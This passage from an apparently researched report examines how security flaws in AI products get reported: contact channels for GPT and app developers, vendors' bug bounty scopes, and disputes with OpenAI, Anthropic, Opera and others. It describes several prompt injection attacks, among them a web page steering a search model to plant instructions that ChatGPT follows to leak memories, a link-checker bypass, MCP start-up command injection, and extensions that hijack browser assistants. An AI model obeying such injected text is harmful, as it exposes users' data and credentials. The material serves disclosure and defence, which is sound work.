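GPTs came with less contact information for reporters. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists seven kinds of information that a developer can enter for a GPT, and none is a contact address. If the GPT has Actions, however, ChatGPT shows users the domain of each outside service and a link to its privacy policy. A reporter trying to reach the people behind an Action may have to start with that link.

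The researchers examined the 500 GPTs with the most conversations and found that 91 used outside services, on 109 domains in total. They could open 92 of the privacy links, while nine were broken, five led only to a home page, two timed out and two returned server errors. These figures, from a table in the paper, add up to 110, one more than the number of domains, and the paper does not explain the difference. One of the broken links was a placeholder that the developer had never replaced. As with plugins, OpenAI required a link but did not review the page behind it.

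About one in six links in the GPT study failed to lead to a privacy policy, while more than a third of plugins had no usable legal page. The GPT study covered only popular products, which developers are more likely to maintain, whereas the plugin study covered the whole store, so the difference does not show that OpenAI had become stricter.

A larger study suggests that counting broken links misses much of the problem. Wu, Jaff and colleagues collected 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 Actions in May 2024 for *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2025). They could download privacy policies for 94 per cent of the Actions, but many of these were the wrong document or no document. Nearly 39 per cent of the policies appeared with more than one Action. Of those that recurred most, a third belonged to other services, such as GitHub or Google, 27 per cent were empty, about 5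 per cent were OpenAI's own policy, and about 4 per cent were tracking pixels, invisible images that websites use to follow visitors.

An automatic link check would count all of these as working. But a reporter who followed one to Google's privacy policy would reach a company that had nothing to do with the Action and could not fix it.

Wu and colleagues suspected that many GPT developers were not experienced programmers. Nearly 2 per cent of the GPTs with Actions included OpenAI Profile, an example Action from OpenAI's tool for building GPTs. It served no purpose in them, and the researchers thought most developers had left it in by accident. About 83 per cent of the Actions came from someone other than the GPT's developer, so a reporter who found that developer might still be contacting the wrong person.

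The study was mainly about privacy. Wu and colleagues found, for instance, that 9 per cent of GPTs with Actions collected passwords, access keys or similar credentials, which OpenAI prohibited. They disclosed all the problem cases to OpenAI and to the relevant outside developers. They do not say how many developers they contacted, how many replied or whether anyone fixed the problems.

### Writing to developers directly

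None of these studies measured how many contact addresses worked, so the best figures come from outside the ChatGPT stores. For *Keys on Doormats* (2026), researchers sent 9,746 emails to parties affected by websites exposing the secret keys they used for online services, and 58 per cent bounced. They had tried several addresses for each site, however, and at least one message reached 68.5 per cent of the sites. For the most sensitive of the remaining sites, including financial, medical and government ones, they searched by hand and found addresses for 61 out of 68. Many contacts that look dead are evidently just hard to find, but few reporters can search by hand for hundreds of recipients.

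Even if a message arrives, it may not reach anyone who understands it. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026) describes an attempt to notify services that leaked customers' data through links in text messages. Only five had a section on security, and two of those had a page for reporting bugs. Most offered only a customer service address or phone number. One service had a detailed disclosure form with an encryption key for confidential reports, but the key had expired nearly three years earlier. The researchers listed 27 domains as unreachable.

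Developers of AI products have not been much more responsive. In *LM-Scout*, Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues (2025) studied Android apps with built-in language models. App developers usually pay for each request to the model, so they limit how much people can use it and for what. The researchers got past at least one of these limits in 127 of the 181 apps they examined by hand. They then built a tool, LM-Scout, that scanned 2,950 apps and automatically gained unrestricted access to the model in 120 of them. Anyone who did the same could have used the model at the developer's expense.

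Google Play, the main Android app store, lists an email address for each developer. Ibrahim and colleagues wrote to these addresses and also used bug bounty programmes where they existed. Many developers did not reply or thought the vulnerabilities were insignificant. By the time the researchers wrote up their findings, 16 apps had better protection, for example because the developer had removed a secret key from the app's code. The researchers don't report how many developers they contacted, so the success rate is unknown. Some of the 16 apps might have improved without their developers being contacted.

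One developer overlooked the email for months and replied only after an attack on the app had caused financial losses. The developer apologised, shared logs of the attack and asked for help with a fix. The address worked and the developer was willing to act, so a second or third email might have prompted a fix before the attack.

Another developer said the problem was in Firebase, Google's toolkit for building apps, and suggested reporting it there. The developer still promised extra protection and offered the researchers a permanent membership as thanks. This was better than just referring the researchers elsewhere, because the app's users did not have to wait for Google.

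Two studies of other AI products had similarly mixed results. One, *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), covered prompt injection vulnerabilities in AI agents that handle email. All four makers of agent frameworks, the toolkits for building such agents, acknowledged the vulnerability report, but only 18 of the 63 app vendors did. The framework makers may have been more used to receiving security reports. The vulnerabilities were still unfixed when the paper came out.

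*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) allows a rough comparison between reporting to platforms and reporting to developers. It studies apps that can be made to reveal the hidden instructions their developers wrote for the model. The researchers reported mainly to the platforms, which they thought should keep such instructions separate from what users see. They also wrote to 368 developers who had supplied contact details. Many of those who replied were surprised that users could extract the instructions. Some, including the developer of a popular travel-planning app, removed personal information from the instructions or cancelled exposed keys. Developers could protect their own secrets quickly in this way, but only the platforms could address the underlying weakness. The platforms had acknowledged the reports, but the researchers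 were still waiting to hear about any fixes.

The most systematic plan for contacting developers comes from a study of ordinary Android apps. In *Okara*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 37,349 apps and found that 8,374 did not properly check the identity of the server they were connecting to, which could let an attacker on the same network read encrypted traffic. They collected developers' email addresses from Google Play and used a language model to find more addresses in documents such as terms of service. They planned to send each contact up to three emails, at least a week apart, identifying the exact app version, the vulnerability type and the affected domains.

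By the time they submitted the paper, Yang and colleagues had sent first emails to the developers of 726 apps and received no replies. They had not yet sent the planned reminders, so the lack of replies doesn't show that the addresses were dead. They still concluded that app stores need more reliable ways to contact developers. Their method would have worked less well in the plugin store, where more than a third of the legal links didn't lead to a legal document.

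They also found a way for reporters to contact fewer people. About 41 per cent of the vulnerable code they traced came from libraries, ready-made components that many apps share, and five libraries accounted for more than four-fifths of that code. As with PluginLab, one repair can serve many products, but here each app developer still has to install the new version.

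## What AI vendors' disclosure policies accept, 2018 to 2026

The right company may still reject a report because its disclosure policy doesn't cover that kind of flaw. OpenAI rejected Yan and colleagues' findings about plugins for this reason. Many policies give reporters little indication of whether a report will be accepted. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* and found that only 18 per cent had a policy that mentioned AI issues.

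### The study of 264 vendors

The University of Edinburgh researchers took their vendors from nine lists of AI products that the research firm Gartner maintains. They included companies that make models, AI apps or tools for building AI, but not companies that had only put a chatbot on their website. For each vendor, they looked for a security.txt file, searched the main bug bounty platforms and the web, and checked the company's own site.

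About 40 per cent of the vendors ran a bug bounty, 16 per cent had an unpaid programme, and 8 per cent published only an address for reports. The researchers found no reporting channel for the other 36 per cent (96 vendors). Only 8 per cent of model providers lacked a channel, compared with 68 per cent of companies selling data science platforms, which may be harder for outsiders to attack.

This left 168 documents. The researchers divided each into standard parts, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour, and found 48 that mentioned AI vulnerabilities. They extracted 422 passages about AI from these 48 and sorted them by theme. Two researchers independently sorted the same 100 passages and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One of them then sorted the rest.

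Gartner's lists favour established products, so the study provides little evidence about the small developers who write many extensions. These developers are probably less likely than the vendors in the sample to have reporting channels. The study also covers only what companies publish, not what they do in practice. For example, Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, has fixed a vulnerability that let a prompt injection run an attacker's code, although its policy does not mention AI.

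### Which flaws are in scope

Piao and colleagues counted how often the policies placed each type of AI flaw in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data the attacker should not see | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a company's model or its inner details) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
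| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its own safety rules) | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (invented answers) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The rates here are calculated from the counts. The paper's text gives slightly different rates in places, such as 42 per cent for harmful output and 17 per cent for hallucination.

The 71 per cent figure for prompt injection is based on only 14 mentions. At most ten of the 264 vendors, fewer than 4 per cent, explicitly accepted such reports. Most of the others did not mention prompt injection, so a reporter would have to submit a report to find out whether they accept it.

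Vendors were most willing to accept flaws they defined by the result, such as one customer reading another's data. The acceptance rate across all such flaws was 91 per cent. A prompt injection that leaks someone's mail is also unauthorised data access, so a reporter would do well to describe the leak before the injection.

Piao and colleagues connect this pattern to a disagreement about what an AI vulnerability is. Some people think only the outcome matters. In their view, if customer data leaks, the company should fix the problem whether the attacker used a faulty database query or a prompt, and an ordinary disclosure policy already covers it. They consider false or offensive answers a different matter, just as nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct an abusive letter. Others think AI flaws need their own rules because they arise from what a model has learned and can't be fixed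 by correcting a line of code.

The first view works well for prompt injection but leaves no one to receive many complaints about AI. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the publicly reported incidents in the study, but only 5 per cent of vendors accepted reports about such content. The 41 per cent figure is probably too high because the incident database relies heavily on the press. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track these reports through a separate safety channel, though they do not ask bounty programmes to accept them all. This seems sensible, since a security engineer can do little about a wrong answer.

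Jailbreaks are harder to classify because some are trivial and others could help someone make a weapon. On 30 June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the industry score their severity with a system modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for ordinary software. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic is drafting the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. With an agreed score, a vendor could accept reports of serious jailbreaks without having to accept reports of trivial ones, such as those that only produce a rude reply.

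### The reasons for turning reports away

Eight vendors excluded flaws for lacking a demonstrable impact, which is probably the best reason they gave. Google, for example, rejects jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session. Without such a rule, triage staff would have to assess the possible damage from every odd answer someone reported. But the damage a prompt injection can do depends on which extensions are connected, and that changes. The image leak that OpenAI declined to fix in April 2023 had become a way to steal passwords by December.

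Seven vendors said that the model was behaving as expected. This is a poor answer when a stranger's text controls the assistant, as in the invented calendar case, though it is fair when a user has deliberately persuaded a chatbot to swear.

As of November 2026, GitHub's rules for its Copilot programming assistant handle this better because they specify what the assistant should never do. GitHub considers it normal for Copilot's coding agent to read the repository it is working on, but wants reports of the agent reaching a different repository.

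Five vendors excluded flaws that nobody could reproduce consistently. A vendor needs some way to reproduce a flaw to check its fix, but attackers can exploit a flaw that works only some of the time. An injection that works one time in ten would succeed about 100 times if an attacker sent it to 1,000 people.

OpenAI's programme for safety flaws, launched on 25 March 2026, requires prompt injections to work at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). A definite threshold is useful because reporters can test against it before they file, but this one is high and would exclude the injection in the example above. Reporters also need more than a handful of attempts to measure the success rate, because a flaw that works 60 per cent of the time has about a one-in-six chance of succeeding fewer than five times in ten attempts.

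Two vendors, including OpenAI, argued that they could not patch the flaws. OpenAI wrote in its July 2024 bounty rules that model safety issues were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". This is largely true of the model itself, but changes to the platform around it can often prevent the harm. OpenAI had partially fixed the image leak this way seven months earlier. Users may need a warning even when no fix is possible.

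Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak (one that works across a wide range of questions) that gets detailed information about biological threats past the company's filters. Anthropic can use these reports to improve the filters, even if it cannot make the model itself immune to jailbreaks.

### How the policies changed

Using archived web pages and the bounty platforms' own records, Piao and colleagues found 205 AI-related changes to the policies of 46 vendors between December 2018 and August 2025. In the earliest, Tripadvisor put its AI product out of scope. The researchers date the next change, Asana's acceptance of prompt injection, to March 2020 in one place and June 2020 in another. Both dates are doubtful, because people only began to use the term "prompt injection" in 2022.

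Only three vendors changed their policies in 2021 and 2022. Seven did so in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. That August, Microsoft published *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023), and in October Google (2023) published a table of the AI reports it would accept. At least 20 vendors changed their policies in 2024, and more than 15 did in the first eight months of 2025.

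More than half of the 205 changes concerned scope. About 38 per cent defined what a vendor accepted and 19 per cent defined what it excluded. Vendors usually dealt with rewards later. Of the 33 bounties with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other vulnerabilities, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

The policies often lagged behind research. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor in the sample explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Some vendors may have accepted them earlier under general rules, so the delay in practice could have been shorter.

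Programmes can also narrow what they accept. In October 2026 Google temporarily stopped taking product vulnerability reports through its open-source bounty after a surge in automated submissions, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026).

Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles. They called 46 proactive for explaining how to report at least some AI flaws. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, gave detailed guidance. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, mostly just listed the products or types of flaw they covered. The remaining eight, including OpenAI, sent AI issues to a separate channel that paid nothing, though OpenAI's safety programme now pays for some of these reports.

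The 115 vendors whose policies did not mention AI still accepted vulnerability reports. For 49 of them, the bounty platform's form had categories for AI flaws, so a reporter could at least label the finding correctly.

Of the 103 restrictive vendors, 96 had no reporting channel and seven explicitly refused AI reports. One of the seven, the Brazilian bank Nubank, described its refusal as temporary. These seven and the 46 proactive vendors add up to 53, five more than the 48 whose policies reportedly mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The paper does not explain the difference.

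### Promises to reporters

Policies that mention AI also promise reporters more.

| Promise | Policies that mention AI | Other policies |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | 67% | 18% |
| A commitment on response times | 65% | 31% |

The other policies include those of vendors that published only an address, and a few lines of text are unlikely to include any promises. If all 21 of these vendors are in that column and made neither promise, excluding them would raise its figures only to about 22 and 38 per cent. Vendors' experience with disclosure probably explains the gap more than AI does. A company with a well-developed disclosure programme is more likely both to offer safe harbour and to have thought about AI flaws.

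Some vendors promised to answer within 90 days, while others promised to answer as soon as possible, which sets no deadline that a reporter can hold them to.

### Where a prompt injection report goes

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all exclude ordinary jailbreaks from their main bounties. They treat prompt injection differently.

OpenAI now has two public programmes, one for security and one for safety. In July 2024 the security bounty accepted problems with the model's responses only if they had a directly verifiable security impact on a service the bounty covered. The safety programme accepts reports of attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, it pays up to $7,500 for serious, consistently reproducible flaws if the report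 also recommends a remedy. OpenAI's staff can move reports from one programme to the other. This is an improvement on 2023, when OpenAI asked Iqbal and colleagues to fill in a separate form for problems with the model.

On 7 May 2026 Anthropic closed its unpaid programme to new reports and sent reporters to its public bounty instead (Anthropic, 2026). Under rules from the same day, the bounty covers only vulnerabilities in Anthropic's infrastructure and code. Problems with what the model writes, such as jailbreaks and hallucinations, go to a separate email address.

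Anthropic's rules do not name prompt injection. If an injection makes Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, run a command without the required permission, the report clearly belongs in the bounty program, but Anthropic warns that it may close such reports as duplicates while it works on a broader fix. The calendar case is less clear because the only failure is the model's response to a piece of text. A reporter could reasonably send it to either address.

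In March 2025, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* already covered injections that the victim could not see and that changed the victim's account or belongings. Google started a separate AI bounty that October, after two of its managers admitted that the scope of its AI rewards had not always been clear, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Briefly's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists two injections that qualify. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other, which closely resembles the calendar case, sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker.

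Microsoft takes reports through one portal for all its products. Its *Copilot Bounty Program*, as revised on 7 April 2026, offers $250 to $30,000 and excludes injections that affect only the attacker. Microsoft bases severity on the damage and on how much the victim has to do. It rates an injection that steals another user's data as critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything and important if the victim has to click.

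Microsoft also tells reporters to take vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. But OpenAI's safety programme covers the hijacking of OpenAI's own agents, which do not include Copilot. A reporter who traced a Copilot injection to the underlying model might therefore find that neither company's bounty clearly covered it. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies that build on someone else's model either forward such reports themselves or say clearly where to send them. Microsoft says where to send them, but that only helps if the other company accepts the report.

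### Whether the policies cover extensions

Piao and colleagues found only three mentions of plugins or programming interfaces as in-scope products among the nine most active vendors in their study. The largest operators have widened their rules since ChatGPT's first plugins, but none has taken general responsibility for extensions.

OpenAI has been inconsistent about accepting plugin reports. When it launched its bounty in 2023, it wanted researchers to examine plugins and connections to other companies' services, according to The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*, but it rejected the plugin findings from Yan and colleagues. Its safety programme now accepts flaws in connectors and MCP integrations if they can cause material harm, SecurityWeek reported. OpenAI requires anyone testing MCP risks to obey the terms of service of the other companies involved, so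 researchers have to check the terms of every extension they test, and some may prohibit testing.

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (14 February 2025) excluded systems run by third parties, even those on Anthropic's web domain. It told reporters to follow those companies' procedures and to report separately to each organisation if a flaw affected several AI services.

Anthropic's bounty rules of May 2026 do not repeat the exclusion, although they still concern Anthropic's own systems. They let Anthropic share a report with third parties, and they offer $100, at Anthropic's discretion, for vulnerabilities that a third party fixes with Anthropic coordinating. CERT/CC recommends this kind of coordination, but Anthropic doesn't promise to provide it, and $100 won't persuade many people to look for such flaws.

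In February 2025 Google limited its general bounty for web services to services that Google or another Alphabet company owned, so a flaw on an outside developer's server would not qualify.

Microsoft's rules look the broadest. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft broadens bug bounty scope to include any vulnerability affecting its services* (2025) reported on 11 December that all of Microsoft's online services were now in scope by default, including those that relied on third-party or open-source components. Gallagher (2025), a vice-president at the Microsoft Security Response Center, promised awards where Microsoft had previously offered none.

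Microsoft's Copilot bounty treats components that Microsoft builds into Copilot differently from extensions that users add. It excludes flaws in applications that users create, and third-party flaws with no qualifying impact on Copilot itself. For a hacking event in February and March 2026, Microsoft also excluded agents that Microsoft 365 Copilot users had designed insecurely.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, runs an MCP server that lets assistants work with a user's GitHub account. It pays for a flaw in the server only if the server returns data or takes an action that the user's credentials should not allow. If text in a repository causes the assistant to misuse the server, GitHub treats this as prompt injection and does not pay, so the reporter has to go to the company that runs the assistant. GitHub's position has some merit because its server, like those of the 2023 plugins, cannot detect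 who prompted a valid request.

### Timing and publication

| Operator and date of rules | Promised response | What the reporter may publish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2025 | Aims to acknowledge reports within three business days | Nothing while OpenAI works on a fix, then on a timeline agreed with OpenAI |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Acknowledgement within three business days | Details after written confirmation from Anthropic |
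| Google, March 2025 (abuse rules) | No fixed time, and some reports may take more than a week to resolve | No rule stated |
| Microsoft, April 2026 (Copilot rules) and July 2026 (general FAQ) | No fixed time in the Copilot rules | Details after coordinating with Microsoft, or the reporter may lose the bounty and be barred from future ones |

None of these rules sets a deadline for a fix. OpenAI came closest in July 2024, when it aimed to let reporters publish within 90 days. In its policy of 20 November 2025, OpenAI (2025) asks for confidentiality until it has a fix or a sufficient mitigation, and sets no time limit. A reporter who follows OpenAI's or Anthropic's rules can't use a disclosure deadline to press for a fix and may have to wait indefinitely.

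Anthropic asks reporters not to reveal a vulnerability to the public or any third party until it gives written permission. Taken literally, this would stop someone who found a flaw involving both Claude and a calendar extension from telling the extension's developer. Anthropic probably doesn't intend this, since it also says that researchers are free to report similar vulnerabilities to other organisations. Reporters would still be safer asking in their first message for permission to contact the developer.

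OpenAI does not assign CVEs for model behaviour, and generally does not for flaws on its own servers. Many ChatGPT vulnerabilities will therefore never have a public identifier, and even after a fix, users may hear of them only if OpenAI or the reporter discloses them publicly.

Anthropic's jailbreak bounty is stricter still. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and need the company's consent to publish a jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. There is a good case for keeping methods of extracting information on biological threats secret, but the secrecy means outsiders can't use the results to judge how well the filters work.

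### Safe harbour in practice

A company can give researchers legal protection without paying them. In July 2024 OpenAI refused to pay for reports about model behaviour but extended its safe harbour to people who researched it within the rules. Other companies could do the same with little extra work, since they would not have to investigate more reports for the bounty.

Safe harbour usually leaves the company a good deal of discretion. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who research and report in good faith under its policy, but it alone decides who has done so. A researcher who disagrees with Anthropic about publication therefore cannot be certain of protection.

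Microsoft faced a dispute of this kind in 2026, over Windows rather than an AI assistant. It criticised the publication of unpatched vulnerabilities without proper coordination, and some researchers read its statement as a legal threat. According to VPN Central's *Microsoft Says It Won’t Pursue Security Researchers After Nightmare-Eclipse Backlash*, Microsoft then said it would not pursue anyone for conducting or publishing research, only for unlawful malicious activity. Microsoft can still bar people from its bounties for publishing without coordination, a much milder penalty than a lawsuit but a serious one for researchers who live on bounties.

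## Operators that stay silent or decline to fix, 2025 to 2026

Operators with a published disclosure policy may still not answer a report or fix the flaw. Since 2025, several researchers have published dated accounts of what happened after they reported flaws to AI assistant companies. Nearly all of these accounts come from the reporters' side, and some of the reporters sell security products, so the accounts are more reliable on dates and replies than on how dangerous a flaw was.

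### The Month of AI Bugs

In 2023, when ChatGPT got plugins, Johann Rehberger first thought of publishing a month-long series on AI vulnerabilities. He published it in August 2025 and concentrated on coding agents, which write programs and can run commands on a developer's computer. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, 27 of which concern 15 named products.

| Product | Posts | What an attacker could do |
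|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | 4 | Steal a developer's secrets, keep a leak going through the agent's memory, give invisible instructions, exploit missing controls on MCP extensions |
| Amazon Q Developer | 3 | Steal secrets, run code, give invisible instructions |
| Google Jules | 3 | Steal data, control the agent remotely, give invisible instructions |
| Devin | 3 | Steal secrets, open the agent's machine to the internet |
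| Amp Code | 3 | Run commands, steal data, give invisible instructions |
| OpenHands | 2 | Steal access tokens, run code |
| ChatGPT, ChatGPT Codex, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Cline, Manus, AWS Kiro, Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server | 1 each | Mostly steal data or run code |

Rehberger found vulnerabilities in every coding agent he reviewed and reported them all to the vendors before publishing. According to Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), many vendors fixed theirs quickly, some within days. Others ignored his reports for months, and a few stopped replying. Some flaws were still unfixed when the series began. He thought some vendors did not know how to handle prompt injection or agents that use tools without asking, and he was alarmed that they kept adding riskier features.

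He gave no counts in that announcement, so we can't tell from it what share of vendors were slow. Prompt injection has no general cure, but the quick fixes weaken that common excuse, because some vendors evidently found a way to limit the damage within days. The titles of two of the three posts on Amp Code, for example, state that the flaw is fixed.

Rehberger also wanted to put pressure on the others. He wrote in Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) that drawing attention to unresponsive vendors would encourage them to act in time. CERT/CC's guidance supports publishing in these cases, since the vendors had been silent for months. Attackers could also read the posts, including those about products with no fix, but users at least got a warning. According to its title, the post on Cline explains how to protect your data, which a vendor's advisory would normally do.

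### Tenable's reports on ChatGPT

Tenable, a company that makes software for finding vulnerabilities, had trouble submitting a report to OpenAI. On 23 December 2024 it asked for a security contact and got an automatic reply referring it to Bugcrowd, the company that runs OpenAI's bug bounty program. A week later Tenable explained that it could not use Bugcrowd and asked for another route. OpenAI replied that it could help only if Tenable joined the program. Later that day an OpenAI employee told Tenable it already had the correct address, and Tenable sent the full report there.

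The log in Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* shows that OpenAI added another person to the conversation on 3 January 2025. Tenable then asked for an update six times, about every two weeks, and the log lists no reply. It ends on 16 March, 76 days after OpenAI received the report, with the vulnerability unfixed. CERT/CC's disclosure deadline would have passed a month earlier.

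Tenable did not explain why it couldn't use Bugcrowd. It may have objected to the confidentiality rules that come with a bounty, since it publishes its own advisories. The first week looks like the mix-up with customer support that CISA warns about.

The flaw was in a barrier OpenAI had built against prompt injection. When a user asks ChatGPT about a web page, a second model, which Tenable calls SearchGPT, reads the page. SearchGPT has no access to the user's memories, the personal details that ChatGPT stores between conversations, so a malicious page should not have been able to steal them. But SearchGPT's answer goes back into the conversation, where ChatGPT reads it. Tenable found that a page could make SearchGPT include instructions in its answer, which ChatGPT then followed. An attacker could do this with a comment under a popular news article, without needing a website.

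Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published on 5 November 2025, describes seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques affecting ChatGPT. In the worst of them, the victim only had to ask a question that led ChatGPT to search the web and find a page the attacker had prepared. Another got past ChatGPT's link checker, which is supposed to block addresses that could carry data to an attacker. The checker allowed every link on one well-known domain, although that domain also redirects visitors to other sites.

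Communication had apparently improved by then. Tenable said that it had disclosed everything to OpenAI and worked directly with the company to fix some of the vulnerabilities. But several of its demonstrations still worked in ChatGPT 5 more than ten months after its first report. Nobody knows how to stop prompt injection altogether, and Tenable considered a systematic fix unlikely soon, but that doesn't excuse the link checker's ordinary mistake of trusting a domain that redirects elsewhere. The mistake weakened the same kind of protection that OpenAI had introduced against the image leak.

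### The dispute over how MCP starts a server

OpenAI never told Tenable that its report was wrong. Anthropic and OX Security, which sells software security tools, disagreed about whether there was a vulnerability.

When an MCP server runs on the same computer as the program that uses it, the program starts the server with a command from a configuration, and the two exchange messages through standard input and output (stdio). Most developers use one of MCP's official software kits to handle this. The kits run whatever command the configuration contains, and if it doesn't start an MCP server, the developer sees an error only after the command has run.

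This is harmless as long as people write their own configurations, but it becomes dangerous when somebody else can supply the command. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes four ways this happened. Some AI frameworks had a web interface where anyone could enter a configuration without logging in. Other products filtered the commands, but OX got past the filter. In some coding tools, a prompt injection could supply the command, and in Windsurf the user didn't have to click anything. Finally, OX got its own test server accepted by nine of the 11 MCP registries it tried.

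OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a summary by a blogger who is harshly critical of Anthropic and promotes his own security tool for agents. Anthropic was the right company to contact. It had given MCP to a foundation within the Linux Foundation in December 2025, but it still maintained the kits, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* points out.

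Anthropic answered that running the command was "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work", that it considered the design a secure default, and that developers were responsible for checking the input. After the report, it changed its security guidance to recommend using stdio adapters with caution. OX told Anthropic that it intended to publish, and Anthropic did not object. OX published in April 2026, at least 84 days after its first message.

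Because Anthropic would not change the kits, OX reported the problem to the affected projects individually, in more than 30 disclosures. Several gave much the same answer as Anthropic. flyingpenguin quotes LangChain, which makes a popular framework for AI applications, as saying that the checks are up to the application's author. The makers of FastMCP, another MCP toolkit, did not consider it a vulnerability. Cursor pointed out that users have to accept changes to the configuration. Google called it a known issue in its Gemini command-line tool and planned no CVE or fix in the near term.

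Other projects did act. OX Security's table of CVEs has ten entries, of which three products (LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT) had a patch, six had only received the report, and one (Upsonic) had the status "Warning". Two entries share a CVE number, so the table contains nine different identifiers, although OX counted ten.

OX's larger figures, more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable servers, also need some care. flyingpenguin attributes 73 million downloads to Anthropic's Python kit, 57 million to LiteLLM and 22 million to FastMCP. The total is 152 million, which is probably the source of OX's download figure. One developer may download the same package hundreds of times, and installing a framework can also download the kit it depends on. The 200,000 is an estimate. The firmest number is the 7,374 vulnerable public servers that OX confirmed through Shodan, a search engine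 for machines connected to the internet. OX also showed that the problem was real by running commands on six live commercial platforms.

### Whether one change upstream would have helped

Anthropic has a good argument. This part of MCP exists to start programs, and a software development kit cannot determine which programs are safe, because a command that is dangerous in one developer's application can be the normal way to start a server in another's. The application is better placed to screen commands because it can distinguish those from its own developer, a logged-in customer or a stranger on the internet.

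A reader who develops agent software went further in the comments on the Tom's Hardware article, arguing that restricting the start-up command achieves nothing if the attacker also controls the server it starts, because the attacker can move the harmful code into the server. This seems right for malicious servers in a registry, but it is much less convincing for the frameworks with an open web interface. There the attacker may be able to do nothing on the machine except submit a command, and a kit that refused arbitrary commands would at least make the attack harder.

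OX bases its argument on the number of developers who made this mistake. If dozens of teams make the same mistake with the same kit, a safer kit will protect more people than dozens of separate warnings, as PluginLab's repair to its framework had shown. Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, also supports OX's argument. It had done what Anthropic expects of developers by allowing only certain commands and removing special characters, but OX bypassed these protections in a single step.

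The Flowise case suggests that developers can't easily solve the problem alone. It also raises doubts about one of OX's four proposals, a list of allowed commands inside the kits, because such a list could fail in the same way. Anthropic adopted none of the four.

| OX's proposal | Effect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Start servers only from a manifest | The kit would no longer accept an arbitrary string as a command | Attackers can write manifests too |
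| Allow only listed commands | The kit would block high-risk programs by default | An allowed program may be able to start a forbidden one |
| Require an explicit "dangerous mode" | Developers would have to switch it on before using commands with changeable parts | Some would switch it on without thinking |
| Require signed manifests in registries | Users could see which verified developer published a server | A signature does not make the server safe |

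The third proposal best addresses Anthropic's objection because the kit would not have to evaluate any commands. It would only stop developers from passing a stranger's text to the operating system without noticing. A developer who had never considered the risk would run into the setting and have to look it up. Developers with legitimate reasons to build commands at runtime would have to change their code, but only once.

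OX was too optimistic in claiming that a change to the kits would protect everyone instantly. Each project would still have to adopt the new version, and each user would have to install it, as with the shared libraries in Android apps. But that is much less work than designing a separate defence for every product.

Little seems to have changed upstream since April. The cautionary note is the only response by Anthropic that OX or its supporters mention, and the IETF draft of June 2026 still found no binding security requirements in the specification. Because Anthropic considers the behaviour intended, it has no reason to issue a CVE or an advisory for it. Developers who use the kits have to learn of the problem from a note in the documentation, from the press, or from a CVE for somebody else's product.

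### Browser assistants in autumn 2026

Operators sometimes reverse a refusal. On 14 October 2025, the browser maker Brave reported a prompt injection vulnerability in Opera Neon, a rival browser whose built-in agent can act on web pages. A malicious page could make the agent look up the user's email address in their Opera account and send it to an attacker. Opera closed the report as "Not Applicable" after three days, then contacted Brave again three days later. According to Brave's *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon*, Brave published only after verifying the fix. Opera acknowledges in its own account that Brave's report included a detailed demonstration, so a lack of detail doesn't explain the initial refusal.

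Opera Neon was also among the five products in a study that Forever Security released in September 2026. The researchers built a single browser extension that could take over the AI features of Chrome, Edge, Perplexity's Comet, Opera Neon and Anthropic's Claude in Chrome. Each assistant accepts commands from one trusted web page, and browsers allow extensions to alter web pages. The attack works only if the victim has installed the malicious extension, and nobody had seen it used outside the researchers' tests.

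The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) lists what each company paid.

| Product | What the extension could do | Bounty | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
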